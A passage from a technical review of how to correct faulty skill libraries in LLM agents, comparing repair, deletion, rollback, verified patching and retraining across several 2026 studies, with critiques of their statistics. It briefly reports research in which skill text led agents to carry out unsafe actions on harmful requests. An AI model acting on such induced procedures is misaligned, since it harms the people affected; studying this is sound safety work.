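| Add a condition of use | Use the function only for suppliers that don't issue drafts | The agent overlooks the condition, or makes the same mistake another way |

How much a correction helps depends on how often the agent uses the skill and what it does otherwise. Let q be the chance that the agent retrieves the skill and follows it, and f the chance that the model makes the same mistake without the skill. If the faulty skill always causes the mistake, the chance of a mistake is

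- before any correction: q + (1 − q)f
- after a correct repair: (1 − q)f
- after deletion: f

With q at 70% and f at 50%, the agent makes the mistake 85% of the time before correction, 15% after a repair and 50% after deletion. Repair lowers the rate more than deletion does because the agent follows a correct procedure instead of improvising. If q is 10%, the same repair lowers the rate from 55% to 45%. Restoring a correct earlier version has the same effect as a repair. Adding a condition to the skill has the same effect as deletion on the tasks the condition excludes and doesn't affect the others.

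This calculation assumes that a skill has no effect unless the agent follows it. But a skill's name and description in the prompt can change the agent's behaviour even when the agent never uses the skill, as Zhang notes in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026).

### What deletion costs

Voyager still completed nearly all its unseen tasks without its library, but it took longer. This suggests that deleting a stored function would mainly slow the agent down.

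This evidence is indirect. The agent without a library never had the stored functions, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4 would rewrite a function after someone deleted it. Wang and colleagues also counted successes without checking whether this agent's code behaved like the stored functions, which someone deleting a function to stop an unwanted behaviour would need to know.

Deletion may not last either. If GPT-4 rewrites a deleted function and the judge approves it, Voyager stores it again. Selm blocks the reuse of retired skills' names, but the same procedure can still return under another name.

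Deleting a skill has more effect when the skill contains something the model wouldn't write by itself. On the flood-risk task in SkillsBench, agents almost always failed without the expert skill.

### Restoring what a rewrite removed

A model's attempt to improve a skill can have some of the same effect as deleting it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models each rewrite the expert skills for 87 SkillsBench tasks 30 times in a row. The models had instructions to find and fix problems but received no tasks or test results. Each model then attempted the tasks with its own rewritten skills.

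The average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after 30. On a separate test of medical calculations, the models scored 78.7% with the final versions and 81.1% with no skill.

The rewrites mostly removed expert material that the models didn't already know. Guo and colleagues measured this by having each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, then checking which items in the expert skills, such as paragraphs and blocks of code, also appeared in the model's own. Across three benchmarks, the rewrites kept 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's skills, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

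The researchers then put lost items back into the final versions for SkillsBench:

| Version of the skill | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% |
| Lost items that the model sometimes writes itself restored | 30.1% |
| Lost items that the model never wrote itself restored | 34.5% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% |

Restoring the items that the model never wrote recovered twice as many points as restoring the others, but there were also more of them. The published loss rates imply roughly 2,600 such items per model and 1,400 of the others, so the amount of restored text may explain much of the difference. The experiment is still good evidence that changing a file changes performance, because the model stayed the same.

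Even after all the lost items were restored, the pass rate was 4.4 points below the original. Restoring a saved copy of the original library is therefore safer than reassembling it, unless the environment has changed since. Yubo Li treats rollback as part of governing a library, but none of the survey's ten operations for changing a library restores an earlier version. Restoring one function can also break newer functions that rely on its replacement.

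Agents can also overlook expert knowledge that is still in the file. Guo and colleagues marked the items that a model never wrote itself and asked the agent in a note to follow them as written. The average pass rate rose by 4.8 points with no other change to the text. All six models improved, though the smallest gain was a single task.

### Repairing one step at a time

*ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) limits what a repair can change. It turns a model's draft skill for a website into a list of steps, each specifying a page element, an action and the expected result. Software runs the skill and compares the page with the expected result. If a step fails, the software reports the step and the type of error, such as a missing button or an invalid input.

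The system then makes one to three small patches. It can replace the page element, correct an input, or add a check or a way to recover. It keeps a patch only if this raises

success − λ × cost − γ × size of the edit

where λ and γ set how much extra work and large edits count against it. In one case, a skill found the right post about the moon but stopped there. The repair added the missing click and the answer, and left the other steps alone.

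On MiniWoB, a set of 20 simple web tasks such as logging in or using a menu, the success rates were:

| Version | GLM-4.6V | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Model's own skill, unrepaired | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Skill rewritten freely after a failure | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Small patches, but no report of where the fault is | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Fault located, but any change allowed | 68.5% | 70.5% |
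| Fault located, small patches only | 77.5% | 81.0% |

Rewriting the skill freely was no better than leaving it alone. Locating the fault and keeping the patch small both helped. However, the software that approved the patches also scored the final results, so the repairs may be partly tailored to that test.

On VisualWebArena, a more realistic set of web tasks, both models did worse with unrepaired skills than with no skill. GLM-4.6V succeeded 12.5% of the time without a skill, 9.4% with its own and 28.1% with a repaired one. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the rates were 28.1%, 10.9% and 37.5%. Lu, Zuo and colleagues give the sample as 100 tasks run three times, but a rate of 12.5% is impossible with 300 runs. All six rates are possible with 64 tasks, so the sample may be smaller than stated.

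Repair did not help on every task. On some MiniWoB tasks, including one that required entering a password, every version failed. On a task with a collapsible section, the agent did better with no skill than with any of the skills, repaired or not.

Locating the fault also helps when a skill is out of date. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, found outdated details, such as old versions of software packages, in 22 of 49 real skills. A model told only that a skill was out of date repaired it correctly 10% of the time, compared with 78% when it was told which detail was outdated and where it appeared in the text. But the researchers counted a repair as correct if the new value had replaced the old one in the file, and didn't run an agent to see whether its behaviour changed. Repairs to login procedures, which can involve several connected steps, failed in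 all three cases.

People can also correct a program without writing code. When Voyager built a house and a portal, people took the place of the judge and described what was wrong with the structure, and GPT-4 revised the program. This does not show that the corrected program would work again on a later task.

### Testing a skill against results

Before repairing a skill, someone has to work out whether the skill was at fault. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, attach conditions to each written skill that software can check against the record of a run. These cover when the skill applies, which steps the agent should take and what it should avoid. For each run, the software calculates

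score = weight of the conditions met / weight of all conditions that apply

The software predicts success if the score is at least 0.7 and the run breaks no required condition. The conditions may be too loose if the agent fails after a prediction of success, or too strict if it succeeds after a prediction of failure.

A model proposes a revision, and the software repeats its predictions for stored runs. The revision enters the library only if the predictions are no worse overall, reject no larger share of successful runs, and have at least the same balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally. For example, one skill warned the agent against repeating itself, and its condition treated two identical actions in a row as a loop. That condition rejected a successful run, so the revision required three. The new version still rejected two thirds of the successful runs it was checked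 on, but it passed because it was an improvement.

After training a model together with its library, Ma and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed only the library. In the household simulator ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 78.6% of the time without skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the final one. The last gain of 6.3 points must come from changes to the library, but those changes include both new skills and revisions of old ones.

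Without the check on stored runs, the system accepted 46 revisions to the library, nine of which made predictions worse on at least one measure, and its success rate was 75.0%. The full system accepted only ten revisions and had a success rate of 95.3%. These rates match fractions of 64 tasks, so the difference is about 13 tasks. The faulty revisions may not explain the whole difference, because the models were also learning while their libraries changed.

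Conditions of use also had a large effect. The agent succeeded 71.9% of the time when the system chose skills only by their similarity to the task, 89.1% when it also checked the conditions, and 95.3% when another model also rejected unsuitable skills.

Skill-V tests a revised skill against old runs without running the agent again. Those runs can become misleading. If a supplier renames its export button, every stored success will still use the old name, so the check could reject the right repair. Skill-V also can't delete a skill and can only keep adding restrictions to a bad strategy.

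### Programs that change the agent's next action

An agent may read a corrected skill and still ignore it. Liu, Ming and colleagues reduce this problem by storing programs that can change an action before the agent carries it out. For example, a program can rewrite a search query that is too narrow to find anything.

The model scored 51.0% on web-search questions with skills as programs and 20.5% with skills as text in the prompt. About 65% of the programs' interventions replaced the agent's action, and the rest added text. This is good evidence that stored code can change behaviour where written advice doesn't.

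A faulty program can also force the agent into a mistake. Liu, Ming and colleagues traced 8.7% of the failures they later recovered to harmful interventions by the programs. New programs meant to correct these interventions lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Accuracy was 36.3% when the system added new programs during training without checking them, 59.3% when the library stayed fixed, and 60.3% when every new program had to run correctly and pass a review by another model.

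Training stopped two types of program, one for failed searches and one for multi-step reasoning, from activating on any of the cases that had triggered them before. Deleting them would probably not change what the agent does on those cases. A program that split complex questions into parts usually stayed active, so deleting it could still change the agent's behavior.

### Correcting the weights instead

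Editing a skill does not change f, the model's own tendency to make the mistake. Training can change f, but developers can't easily predict how broadly the training will affect the model's behavior.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

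These accounts are compatible, because how broadly training changes a model's behavior seems to depend on what the model learns from. Developers have to test the model in many situations to find out how broad the change is. The effect of editing a stored function is easier to reverse, and easier to trace using the library's text and a log of calls.

Editing a skill is therefore better suited to fixing a mistake in one procedure, such as downloading drafts. It wouldn't stop an agent from paying doubtful invoices in general, because the agent could pay them without using the function. Training might stop this, but it might also make the agent refuse valid invoices. The experiments at Anthropic concerned ethical conduct, not procedural errors, and nobody seems to have compared editing and training as ways to correct the same fault.

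### Changing skills at random

To test this directly, researchers could take a library of working code skills and randomly choose which to edit, delete, restore to an earlier version or restrict with a condition. The agent would then attempt related and unrelated tasks several times each, while the researchers recorded its actions and whether it succeeded. Some edits should add a harmless detail that the model wouldn't produce on its own, such as an unusual file name. If that detail appeared in the agent's work, it would almost certainly have come from the edited skill. Only some of the agents tested should be able to write deleted skills again.

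No published experiment seems to do all of this, but some do part of it. *SkillBrew* (2026) describes a system that repeats a run without one skill, then has a model decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove that skill. A single pair of runs can be misleading. For example, an agent might succeed half the time with or without a useless skill. If the runs are independent, removing that skill will appear to turn failure into success in 25% of pairs and success into failure in another 25%.

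Comparing the steps of paired runs, one with a skill and one without, can show how the skill changes behaviour. In one pair from *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), the skill ended with an instruction to save and document the work. The agent with the skill stopped there, while the agent without it went on to check its results. This is only one pair, but the instruction is a plausible cause of the difference.

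*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests edits on a larger scale. The researchers gave agents harmful requests and removed the procedures from the skills' text, while keeping the choice of skills the same. The rate of unsafe actions fell by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 percentage points on three benchmarks, so the edits changed what the agents did, not just how often they succeeded.

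Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, come closest to random deletion. For each of seven models, they ran 15 practice tasks 12 times, and each time hid every written skill with a probability of 60%. The effect of a skill on a task is

success rate with the skill − success rate without it

With GPT-5.1 and a library of 103 skills, each skill's estimated effect varied between tasks, by at least 0.4 for over 90% of the skills. The researchers conclude that most skills help on some tasks and hurt on others. But each estimate compares a group of about five runs with a group of about seven, which gives a standard error of up to 0.29. Across 15 tasks, chance alone could often produce a range of 0.4, even for a skill that has no effect.

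A test on 168 new tasks gives better evidence. For each task, the software hid the skills that had seemed harmful on similar practice tasks. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate from about 70% to 77.4%. Hiding the skills that had seemed most helpful lowered it by 4.7 points. Removing a few written skills can change how well an agent does on new tasks. However, the study didn't test edited skills or code, and agents couldn't write the missing skills again.

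The effects also reached unrelated tasks. In one example, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit on a small countertop. It failed with the full library and succeeded when the software hid two rules, one about checking playback on Spotify. The agent normally had the whole library in its prompt, so a rule for one app could interfere with its work in another. A library that retrieves only relevant skills would probably have left the Spotify rule out of the prompt.
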